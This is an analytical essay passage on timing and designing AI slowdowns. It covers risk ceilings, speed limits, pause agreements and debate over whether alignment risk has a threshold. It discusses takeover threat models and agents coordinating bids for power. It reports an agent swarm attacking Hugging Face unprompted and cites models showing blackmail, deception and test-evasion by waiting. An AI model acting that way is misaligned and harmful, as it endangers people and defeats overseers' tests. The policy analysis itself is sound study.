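Gan's preference for early pauses assumes that safety research is equally productive at every capability level and that its results never go out of date. He relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting at once is still best. If half of what researchers learn stops applying by the end, the best time to start is month 2.1, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both happen, it is best to wait until month 9.2, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 percent, from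 30 percent with an immediate pause. In the scenario, how the laboratory uses the pause matters far more than when it starts. A year's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the freed compute goes to safety research, and by 12 if all compute serves customers.

### How a risk ceiling brings back a threshold

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow the frontier, starting with the easiest to set up:

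- a temporary pause, for example by making companies spend all their compute on customers;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

The group thinks a limit on risk is the ideal rule if the government and the assessors apply it well, because it restrains a company only when restraint makes people safer. A company could also comply by choosing safer designs or withdrawing a misaligned model. But assessors would have to forecast the danger of systems that don't exist yet, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

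Gan's risk ceiling limits the hazard rate to 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. He combines it with his limit on delay, which he sets at 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

In the hazard formula, each bit of safety knowledge lowers the risk a little. The ceiling turns this smooth relationship into a requirement. When the final model arrives, its state hazard alone, after protection, must be no higher than the ceiling:

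h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ ceiling

Taking logarithms gives the minimum safety stock,

S ≥ ln[h(1)/ceiling]

In the scenario, the final model's unprotected state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so it has to halve about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. The natural logarithm of 57, 4.05, is the required amount, A, in a threshold model. The laboratory must accumulate that amount within 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months allowed for delay.

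The same requirement applies at every earlier capability level F, where the stock must be at least ln[h(F)/ceiling]. This has the same form as Carlsmith's condition for keeping the capability frontier inside the safety range. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory running at full speed exceeds the ceiling in month 13.1, five months before the end.

The regulator has partial control over this threshold, unlike the difficulty of alignment. Tightening the ceiling raises the threshold only logarithmically, as the following table shows for the same final model. The shortest learning time assumes that safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies and gets all the compute.

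| Ceiling, hazard per month | Halvings required | Shortest learning time | Lowest productivity that could meet the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 4.8 | 14.2 months | 0.47 of the fitted value |
| 0.049 (the scenario) | 5.8 | 17.2 months | 0.57 |
| 0.025 | 6.8 | 20.1 months | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 9.2 | 27.0 months | 0.90 |

The last column is the learning time divided by the 30 months available. With all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. If research is only half as productive as fitted, a halving takes 5.9 months and 5.8 halvings take more than 34 months, so no schedule can deliver what the regulator promised. Pausing or reordering the work doesn't help, because the laboratory still has to produce the knowledge and can't do so any faster.

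A regulator therefore needs evidence that productivity is at least 0.57 of the fitted value before guaranteeing both the ceiling and the limit on delay. Even that isn't enough, because a laboratory that put all its compute into safety for 30 months would never build the final model. If the evidence is wrong, the regulator has to either let the hazard rise above the ceiling or let the rival catch up. This wouldn't automatically cause catastrophe, as falling below a natural threshold would, because the danger still changes smoothly with S.

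How strict a ceiling is also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and gets the same 0.57 each time, but only because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the final hazard would have to be halved about 2.1 times instead of 5.8. Two regulators who agree about the ceiling and about safety research can therefore still disagree about whether anyone can meet the ceiling.

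### Learning first, then developing

Gan proposes to meet the ceiling and the limit on delay with a strategy called "learn, then replay". For 12 months the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and keeps capability at its starting level. It then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can continue to produce safety knowledge while the models improve.

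The policy meets the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as fitted. At that productivity, the learning year adds 1.96 to the safety stock and the 18 months of development add 2.78, for a total of 4.74. This is 0.69 more than the minimum because the laboratory is still advancing at full pace when it reaches the last level. The step hazard there equals the state hazard, so their sum has to be halved once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted productivity, Gan's results neither provide a policy that works nor rule one out.

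At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure is for the fitted productivity, at which the policy leaves 2 percent. If research were less productive and models equally dangerous, the risk at full speed would be higher, reaching 93.5 percent with research half as productive.

Customers get nothing from the laboratory for 30 months, which loses 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. A regulator who could rule out anything below the fitted productivity could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning, which loses 4.1 percent. That version leaves an 8 percent risk because it has no spare safety knowledge. In this scenario, better measurement of safety research is worth about nine percent of the five-year value, before counting any effect on the research itself.

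The main weakness of learning first is that it relies on early lessons staying useful. If half of the knowledge stops applying along the way, the policy succeeds only if research is about 1.07 times as productive as fitted, so it fails at the fitted value.

### Why a monthly ceiling can leave the total risk high

A ceiling limits the danger in each month but not the number of dangerous months. The AI Futures Project gives the example of three companies that each run a risk of 1 percent a month. The cumulative hazard then reaches 0.51 in 17 months, a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance rises to 59 percent after 30 months. Gan's ceiling guarantees only that the chance over 30 months stays below about 77 percent, which is slightly higher than the chance at full speed.

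How a laboratory complies with the ceiling therefore matters a great deal. Gan simulates one that changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling in month 13.1, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety. It finishes in month 30, and its last 17 months, at or near the ceiling, add about 0.83 to the cumulative hazard. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 64.5 percent, whereas it is 2 percent for the laboratory that learned first under the same ceiling.

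Once a laboratory is at the ceiling, further safety progress lets it move faster but doesn't lower the monthly hazard, so total risk falls only because the laboratory spends fewer months there. A limit on the cumulative hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, though Gan notes that it would face the same problem with the date.

When research goes worse than expected, rules that fix how companies use compute keep the dates fixed and let the risk vary, while a ceiling fixes the monthly risk and lets the dates vary. In the next table, Gan adjusts the rules to cause 12 months of delay, except for the last one, which causes none. He also rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. The figures are the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, and a minus sign means the risk rises.

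| Rule | Safety research as fitted | Half as productive | Three times as productive by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −20.8 | 65.0 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | 18.9 |
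| More safety compute, taken from customers | 29.1 | 14.9 | 35.9 |

The ceiling is the best rule if safety research grows much more productive as AI improves. It is the worst if research is weak, because the laboratory then stays at the ceiling for so long that the total hazard is higher even though the monthly hazard is lower. Rules that put more compute into safety from early on do fairly well in every column.

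The AI Futures Project prefers risk assessments for reasons that involve things Gan's ceiling leaves out, such as choosing safer designs and withdrawing misaligned models. His simulated laboratory can respond only by slowing down and doing more safety research. The poor result in the middle column is therefore evidence against a rigid ceiling that companies meet with as little effort as possible, not against every form of risk assessment.

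### Speed limits when a company knows more than its regulator

In Gan's model, the regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, but the laboratory follows the rules. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that may know more than the regulator and has different interests, because it suffers less of the harm from a dangerous technology than society does or gets more of the gains from a good one.

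In their model the technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at first. People learn which it is by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so it may leave society with a harmful technology, while waiting postpones the benefits of a good one.

A small example shows why the company and society may disagree. Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being good, and that using it gains 1 a year if it is good and loses 1 a year if it is bad. Everyone learns which it is after the first year, and only two years matter. Launching now commits society to both years, for an average gain of 0.2 a year, or 0.4 in total. Waiting yields nothing in the first year and an average of 0.6 in the second, because people launch only if the technology turns out to be good. Society should wait. A company that bears half the harm expects 0.8 from launching now and 0.6 from waiting,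 so it launches.

An adaptive speed limit fixes this by capping how far the company may scale up at each date and changing the cap as the regulator learns more. Here the cap would be zero in the first year and would then rise only if the news was good. In general, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no system of taxes or caps gives society a better worst-case result than this cap when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. If the company has no private information, the cap makes it follow the regulator's best path, so no other policy could do better. If it has private information, it may choose to go slower than the cap allows. Any reason strong enough to slow the company down also makes slowing down good for society, because the company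 is more willing to take risks than society is.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only such rule that the regulator will never want to replace. Under other rules, a company might slow down or speed up to influence the next version of the rule, or the regulator might learn enough to regret its original plan.

The discussion so far concerns waiting to find out whether a technology is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo also let a bad technology become good over time, for example because safety researchers solve the problem, and they assume this change is equally or less likely at larger scales. The speed limit keeps both properties. In this version, safety is binary at each moment, but the best policy is gradual because the regulator knows only the probability that the technology has become good.

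Their result doesn't solve the problem Gan raises. To set the cap, the regulator still has to judge how quickly a bad technology is likely to become good, that is, how productive safety research is. The guarantee protects against the company's hidden knowledge and motives, but not against an error in that judgment. Irreversibility also describes some AI developments better than others. A company can't recall a model whose files anyone can download, but it can stop running an internal model, which is one of the responses the AI Futures Project wants to encourage.

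### A rival that keeps going

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider one company, and Gan's model of the ceiling includes a rival only as a limit on delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the rival as a second country with its own capability, safety knowledge and chance of causing a catastrophe. The rival starts six months behind and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's advances, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

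If the follower races, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's. A rule limiting AI research to older models has the same effect. Both slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum compute shares instead spread the delay over the whole period. The AI Futures Project's advice to concentrate delay near the end is therefore harder to justify for a country acting alone, even if late safety research is more productive.

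An agreement to pause together would avoid that problem, but it becomes less stable over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. As this time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them.

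The 18.9-month figure depends on the payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan assumes. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries verifiably do matching safety research during the pause, it lasts 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement has a five-year pause, longer than any of these changes would support by itself.

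Even the shorter pause, 18.9 months, would make the risk ceiling easier to guarantee. If it replaced the 12 months of permitted delay and the ceiling stayed the same, the laboratory would have almost 37 months to accumulate the required safety stock. The lowest productivity at which it could meet that deadline would fall from 0.57 to about 0.47 of the fitted value.

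## Whether AI safety comes in degrees: arguments and evidence

Gan, Bostrom and the other modellers choose a risk curve and work out what follows from it. Nobody can check the choice directly, because nobody has yet built an AI system able to cause the catastrophe. Arguments about the real curve therefore rely on general reasoning and on the behaviour of much weaker systems.

### The first critical try

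The best-known argument for a threshold is that people will get only one attempt at aligning the first AI able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He compares today's alignment methods to the sigmoid, a complicated, fragile formula that most neural networks used for decades before researchers discovered that a much simpler one works far better. He thinks alignment may have simple, robust solutions too, but that people will have only the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try. He doesn't claim that people couldn't solve the problem if they had a hundred years to work on it.

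In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith restates the argument in two steps. First, at some point someone builds an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. Second, from then on, people survive only if it doesn't try. Before that point, they can rely on limits to what an AI can do.

This is a threshold in capability, and it doesn't determine the shape of the risk curve. Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a bottle of water also gets only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but the risk is tiny. People landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning enough in lower-stakes conditions that resembled the real ones.

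Suppose each new generation of AI has a 30 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. In early generations a fault means some months of repairs, but in the first generation able to take over it means catastrophe. If extra safety work lowers the 30 percent to 25, it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, as in any graded model. A binary model requires the further assumption that methods tested on weak systems either carry over to strong ones completely or fail completely. Carlsmith thinks much of the real worry is that practice on weaker systems won't teach people enough, for example because a capable AI would work against their attempts to learn its motives.

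Some researchers now think they are learning a good deal about alignment from practice. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026), he says people can fail at alignment many times, still be fine, and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models to see which remedies work on them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can learn to catch misalignment and fix it, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a ball out of the gutter.

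All of this works only while people can still correct the system, and the same researchers expect it to get harder. Leike told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that many current methods start to break down once models are far above human ability. Amodei, quoted in the same article, expects trouble especially when systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

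Garriga-Alonso's case also depends on progress being smooth, an assumption that looks weaker now than when he made it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Faster progress leaves less time to learn from each failure before AI reaches the next level of capability.

Amodei was also reacting to an incident when he called for a slowdown. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so people could learn from the failure. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, warnings do come before the critical try, but perhaps not long before it.

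### Whether any system gains a decisive lead

There may be no single critical try if no single AI ever gains a decisive advantage. Garriga-Alonso expects none to, because new models need so much capital and improve fairly slowly during training. Carlsmith thinks this isn't guaranteed but is worth working for, by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology faster than any one system can gain on it. The difficulty is that people may need a superintelligent AI to defend them against a superintelligent hacker. AI agents would then hold a growing share of the world's power between them, even if no single one could take over. Carlsmith therefore separates four kinds of advantage:

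| Kind of advantage | How humans lose power | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | Keeping the rest of the world strong relative to every single system |
| Coordination | Several agents take over together | Relying less on AI agents for defence, and blocking the channels they could coordinate through |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without any agreement | Hard to prevent, because blocking communication is not enough |
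| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Correcting each case before the next one |

Agents could bid for power at the same time without any plan. A war might improve every agent's chances at once, or one agent's bid might prompt the others to join in before people reassert control. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents can also coordinate. Amodei describes the swarm as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

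Suppose ten agents each have a 10 percent chance of making a bid for power, and people can contain three bids but not four. If the agents act independently, the chance of four or more bids is 1.3 percent. If safety work cuts each agent's chance to 5 percent, that risk falls to 0.1 percent. Even with a sharp threshold at the fourth bid, the risk falls smoothly and steeply as each agent becomes safer. If a shared cause makes all ten agents bid or hold back together, the risk falls only from 10 percent to 5 percent. Copies of the same model are probably closer to this correlated case, so having many agents protects people less than their number suggests.

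### Machines that need every part

Some engineering failures are all-or-nothing because a part, such as a seal, either holds or doesn't. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets, were too cold to hold back hot gas. Someone who thinks of alignment this way can accept that some level of alignment is good enough and still expect no benefit from getting close to it.

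Challenger's O-ring seals would either hold or fail, but the risk of failure came in degrees. Earlier shuttles had come back with damaged O-rings, and engineers argued against the launch because they expected the seals to work worse in the cold. NASA could have lowered the risk by waiting for a warmer day.

Alignment might still behave rather like a threshold if many parts all have to work. If a method has ten independent parts, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that the whole method works is 0.8^10, or 11 percent. Improving one part to 90 percent raises that chance only to 12 percent. Improving all ten to 90 percent raises it to 35 percent, and improving all ten to 99 percent raises it to 90 percent. The chance of success rises gradually, but early improvements add very little and late ones add a lot. A field could therefore work for years with hardly any effect on the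 risk, as if it had not yet reached a threshold.

### Small errors in goals

An older argument for a threshold concerns what a very powerful AI would do with slightly wrong goals. Carlsmith sets it out in an essay on what it would mean to solve alignment, the first in his series. According to the argument, a superintelligence with long-term goals would resist correction, and nobody could contain it by restricting what it can do or by giving it rules such as "don't lie". It would push the world as far as possible towards its goals, and unless those were exactly right, the result would be worthless to humans. If this idea, known as value fragility, is true, an AI with almost the right values is nearly as bad as one with entirely wrong values, and only an AI with exactly the right values is safe.

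How much a small error matters depends on the kind of error. Imagine that people care about two goods, freedom and comfort, and that an AI divides the world's resources between them. If a and b are the shares that go to each, let the value of the result be

value = √(a × b)

An even split of resources between freedom and the other good is best for people, and a world that lacks either good is worthless. An AI that cares about both but puts 60 percent of the weight on freedom would split the resources 60 to 40, which would give people 98 percent of the best possible value however powerful the AI became. An AI that cares only about freedom does more harm the more power it has. If it can shift the split to 75 to 25, people lose 13 percent of the value. At 95 to 5 they lose 56 percent, and if the AI has complete control they lose everything.

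An AI with values close to ours would therefore do little harm if it weighted the same things somewhat differently, but enormous harm if its values left something out. The way modern language models are trained makes the first kind of error somewhat more likely than people once expected. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like that. Current models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso says in Transformer that they now understand human values fairly innately. But a model can understand a value without acting on it, and researchers who try to elicit bad behaviour from these models have found blackmail, deception and cheating.

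Carlsmith doesn't accept the steps that lead to value fragility. He thinks people can probably restrict what a superintelligence can do, rules in its motives can probably help, and people shouldn't give up on being able to correct it or shut it down. He finds the extreme version of value fragility counterintuitive and isn't sure what a milder version should look like. In a 2026 essay, he adds that the argument applies to differences between humans too. If slightly different values lead to a worthless future, then giving great power to almost any other person would too.

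Carlsmith's own view contains a kind of threshold, though, because superintelligent systems will probably help to design their successors. He wants them to stay within a "basin of corrigibility", where they are motivated to keep later systems safe and open to correction. If each generation removes 20 percent of the errors it inherits, about a tenth remain after ten generations, whereas if each adds 20 percent, the errors grow about sixfold. A modest improvement in how well each system corrects the next can therefore determine whether the future gets steadily safer or steadily worse, which is close to an all-or-nothing result.

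### What it means to solve alignment

People who say that alignment must be "solved" by the deadline usually don't say what solving it would involve. Carlsmith's definition starts from two goals, staying safe and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. By safety he means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers become the dominant actors on Earth. On his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

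Carlsmith also describes two ways to avoid catastrophe without solving the problem:

| Outcome | Do people keep control? | Do they build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | Yes | No | No agents to use |
| Handling it | Yes | Yes | No, only for limited tasks or in tight confinement |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
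| Failing | No | Perhaps | No |

People are now avoiding the problem. Those who avoid or handle it might still get the benefits by other means, such as narrow AI systems, AI that doesn't act as an agent, or enhanced human minds. Carlsmith calls getting both safety and the benefits "victory", and getting only safety "costly non-failure".

Each route requires its own amount of safety stock. If using a superintelligence freely requires 150 units and using it only for mathematics in a sealed environment requires 60, researchers who have 100 units when they build the first one can handle the alignment problem without being able to solve it. A group that believes it must solve alignment or die would wrongly conclude that its 100 units were useless.

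Solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense doesn't guarantee survival. One developer might solve it when someone else's rogue AI is already spreading, or when reckless rivals hold most of the power. Carlsmith deliberately sets a lower standard than many writers do. His standard doesn't require a method that works on the most powerful AI possible, keeps up with extremely careless competitors, or lasts forever, and it doesn't require an AI that shares people's values completely. He mainly wants safe superintelligent help with the harder problems that come next.

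His definition also turns matters of degree into a yes or no. It requires only that people be roughly able to get the main benefits, and that a superintelligence be far better than experts at nearly everything, not as capable as possible. Rogue AI systems might control only part of civilisation, which he doesn't count as a full loss of control. Catastrophes could therefore differ greatly in size, and a model with only two outcomes leaves out these differences.

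### Graded ratings and yes-or-no releases

Developers describe the safety of their own models in degrees. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models will go badly wrong from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September, also rates misalignment risk as low. The change in rating shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or grown twentyfold. The ratings also describe current systems, so a "low" rating for a model that probably couldn't take over if it tried doesn't give the probability that a model that could take over would go badly wrong.

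A developer has to pick a cut-off for release even if safety varies smoothly, so OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests isn't evidence that safety itself has a threshold. Releases can also be partial. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and then, as The Indian Express reports, gave it to a limited set of users.

Ratings like these are based on tests in which researchers run a model many times and count how often it misbehaves. The resulting rate is useful for harms that add up, such as leaked data or deleted files. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate is probably below 0.3 percent (95 percent confidence). That still allows up to 3,000 incidents over a million similar tasks. Halving the rate halves the expected number of incidents, so safety from harms that add up comes in degrees.

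Such rates are much weaker evidence about takeover. An AI that wanted power would have reason to wait until it could win, so a rate of zero in a test where it can't win could come from either a safe system or one that is waiting. A high rate in today's models doesn't prove that later ones will be dangerous either, since developers may fix the cause. Tests of one agent at a time may also miss what agents do in groups, and a group carried out the Hugging Face attack.

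Rates of misbehaviour are better evidence about the race in the near term. If misbehaviour becomes more common or more serious from one generation to the next despite more safety work, then the safety stock is falling behind the capabilities of current systems. If researchers also recorded how much work it took to halve the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour, they would measure the productivity that Gan has to guess. But projecting that figure to superhuman systems assumes that people can still tell good behaviour from bad, and Leike and Greenblatt expect that ability to weaken.

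Researchers who give overall probabilities also mostly reason in degrees. Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer, writes that "risk is very elastic to how much people try" and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. In economics, elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 percent. On the halving curve R = 2^(−S/100), where R is risk and S is the stock of safety work, 1 percent more safety work removes about 0.7 percent of the risk at a stock of 100 units and 1.4 percent at 200 units. If safety instead depended on reaching a known threshold far above the current stock, 1 percent more work would not reduce the risk.

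In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Given that assumption, the drop cannot come from safety work he expects people to do later. He lowered his estimate mainly because he found current models more aligned than he had expected, which in a threshold model amounts to lowering his estimate of A.

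Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but says companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids. A millionfold reduction is about 20 halvings. At the rate Gan fitted to his scenario, one halving every 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety research, that would take nearly five years. Gan's figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that risk can decline steadily and still be far from an acceptable level.

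### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei's case for an "extra year or two" treats the arrival of "critical levels of capability" as a deadline and risk as a matter of degree, which alignment work could greatly reduce before then. He thinks a year is worth more now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, he says, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models), more testing, and greater "operational excellence".

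Operational excellence mostly means making fewer mistakes, and each mistake developers avoid lowers the risk a little. Amodei developed this view in November, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. He opposes a full pause because he wants the benefits of AI and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

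In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei asserts rather than argues that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but he objects to assuming that this will continue.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping to do the research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

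The two positions differ less than they seem to if risk falls by a constant share each year. The next table starts from an illustrative risk of 50 percent.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after two years | Time until risk is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.5% | 37 years |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5.6 years |
| 70% | 4.5% | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, two extra years remove three quarters of it, as Amodei hopes, but reducing it to 1 percent still takes nearly six years, as Lifland warns. Across his essays, Amodei claims more than this. He says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he presents slowing down, rather than pausing, as enough. That requires progress at close to the speeds in the last two rows, and he gives no evidence for progress that fast.

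### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, made a longer case in the tenth essay of his series. He starts from what looks like a threshold, which is that people will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. He thinks opponents who accept that some realistic scenarios are like this are in effect planning to die in them.

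Carlsmith, however, bases his estimate of how long to wait on the level of background risk. He puts the risk of other existential catastrophes at about 0.1 percent a year and the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year. Given these figures, in a world that could start and stop a slowdown at will, delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He worries most that the world might become much more dangerous in other ways during the wait, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons.

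Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure for deaths, 2.5 percent of people a year, is too high, and uses 0.75 percent instead. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using Carlsmith's figure in Bostrom's basic model lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent. Carlsmith's figure is better for a short wait, because it is the share of people who die in a year. Over a longer wait, the people now alive grow older and die at a higher rate, so the best delay is probably between 8 months and 11 years.

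Carlsmith weighs each year's gain against each year's danger, so he criticises some of his fellow advocates of restraint. Some, he says, would continue it even if the risk from misalignment were 1 percent or less, or until someone had a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk was still falling. He also doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem once and for all during a single pause. He would prefer approval at each new level of capability, with standards that people might relax if unapproved projects were catching up. In his model of the safety range, a system is either inside or outside the range, but under this approval scheme the regulator decides how much risk of being outside to accept.

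Restraint between rivals also depends on how much the risk falls with time. Carlsmith imagines that your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and if the rival does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent and they share influence over the future. When the rival rushes, you have good reason to rush too. When it holds back, rushing adds 40 points of extinction risk, so holding back can be the better choice for both without any enforcement. *Against racing to AGI* instead gives racing the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

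Suppose a world led by your own country is worth 1 to you, extinction is worth 0, and a shared world is worth w. If slowing down lowers the risk of extinction from 50 to 10 percent, you prefer mutual restraint when 0.9 × w is more than 0.5, which means w is more than about 0.56. If slowing down lowers the risk only to 45 percent, w has to be more than about 0.91. Someone who thinks alignment is far out of reach has to expect something like the second case, in which each country gives up a lot for a small reduction in risk.

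How people would use the time depends on the same belief. Carlsmith mainly wants AI systems to do alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow. Yudkowsky and Soares think even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment, and they would use a pause to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to living brains. Copying human brains into computers could produce faster researchers, but he thinks that is also far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

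A pause that long would be hard to maintain. Carlsmith cites research showing that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to be slower during a real pause, and he thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could maintain one for at least a few years. If A is decades of work away, a few years are unlikely to be enough. Carlsmith expects the easiest and most useful alignment research to come first, so he thinks the first few years of any pause would be the most valuable.
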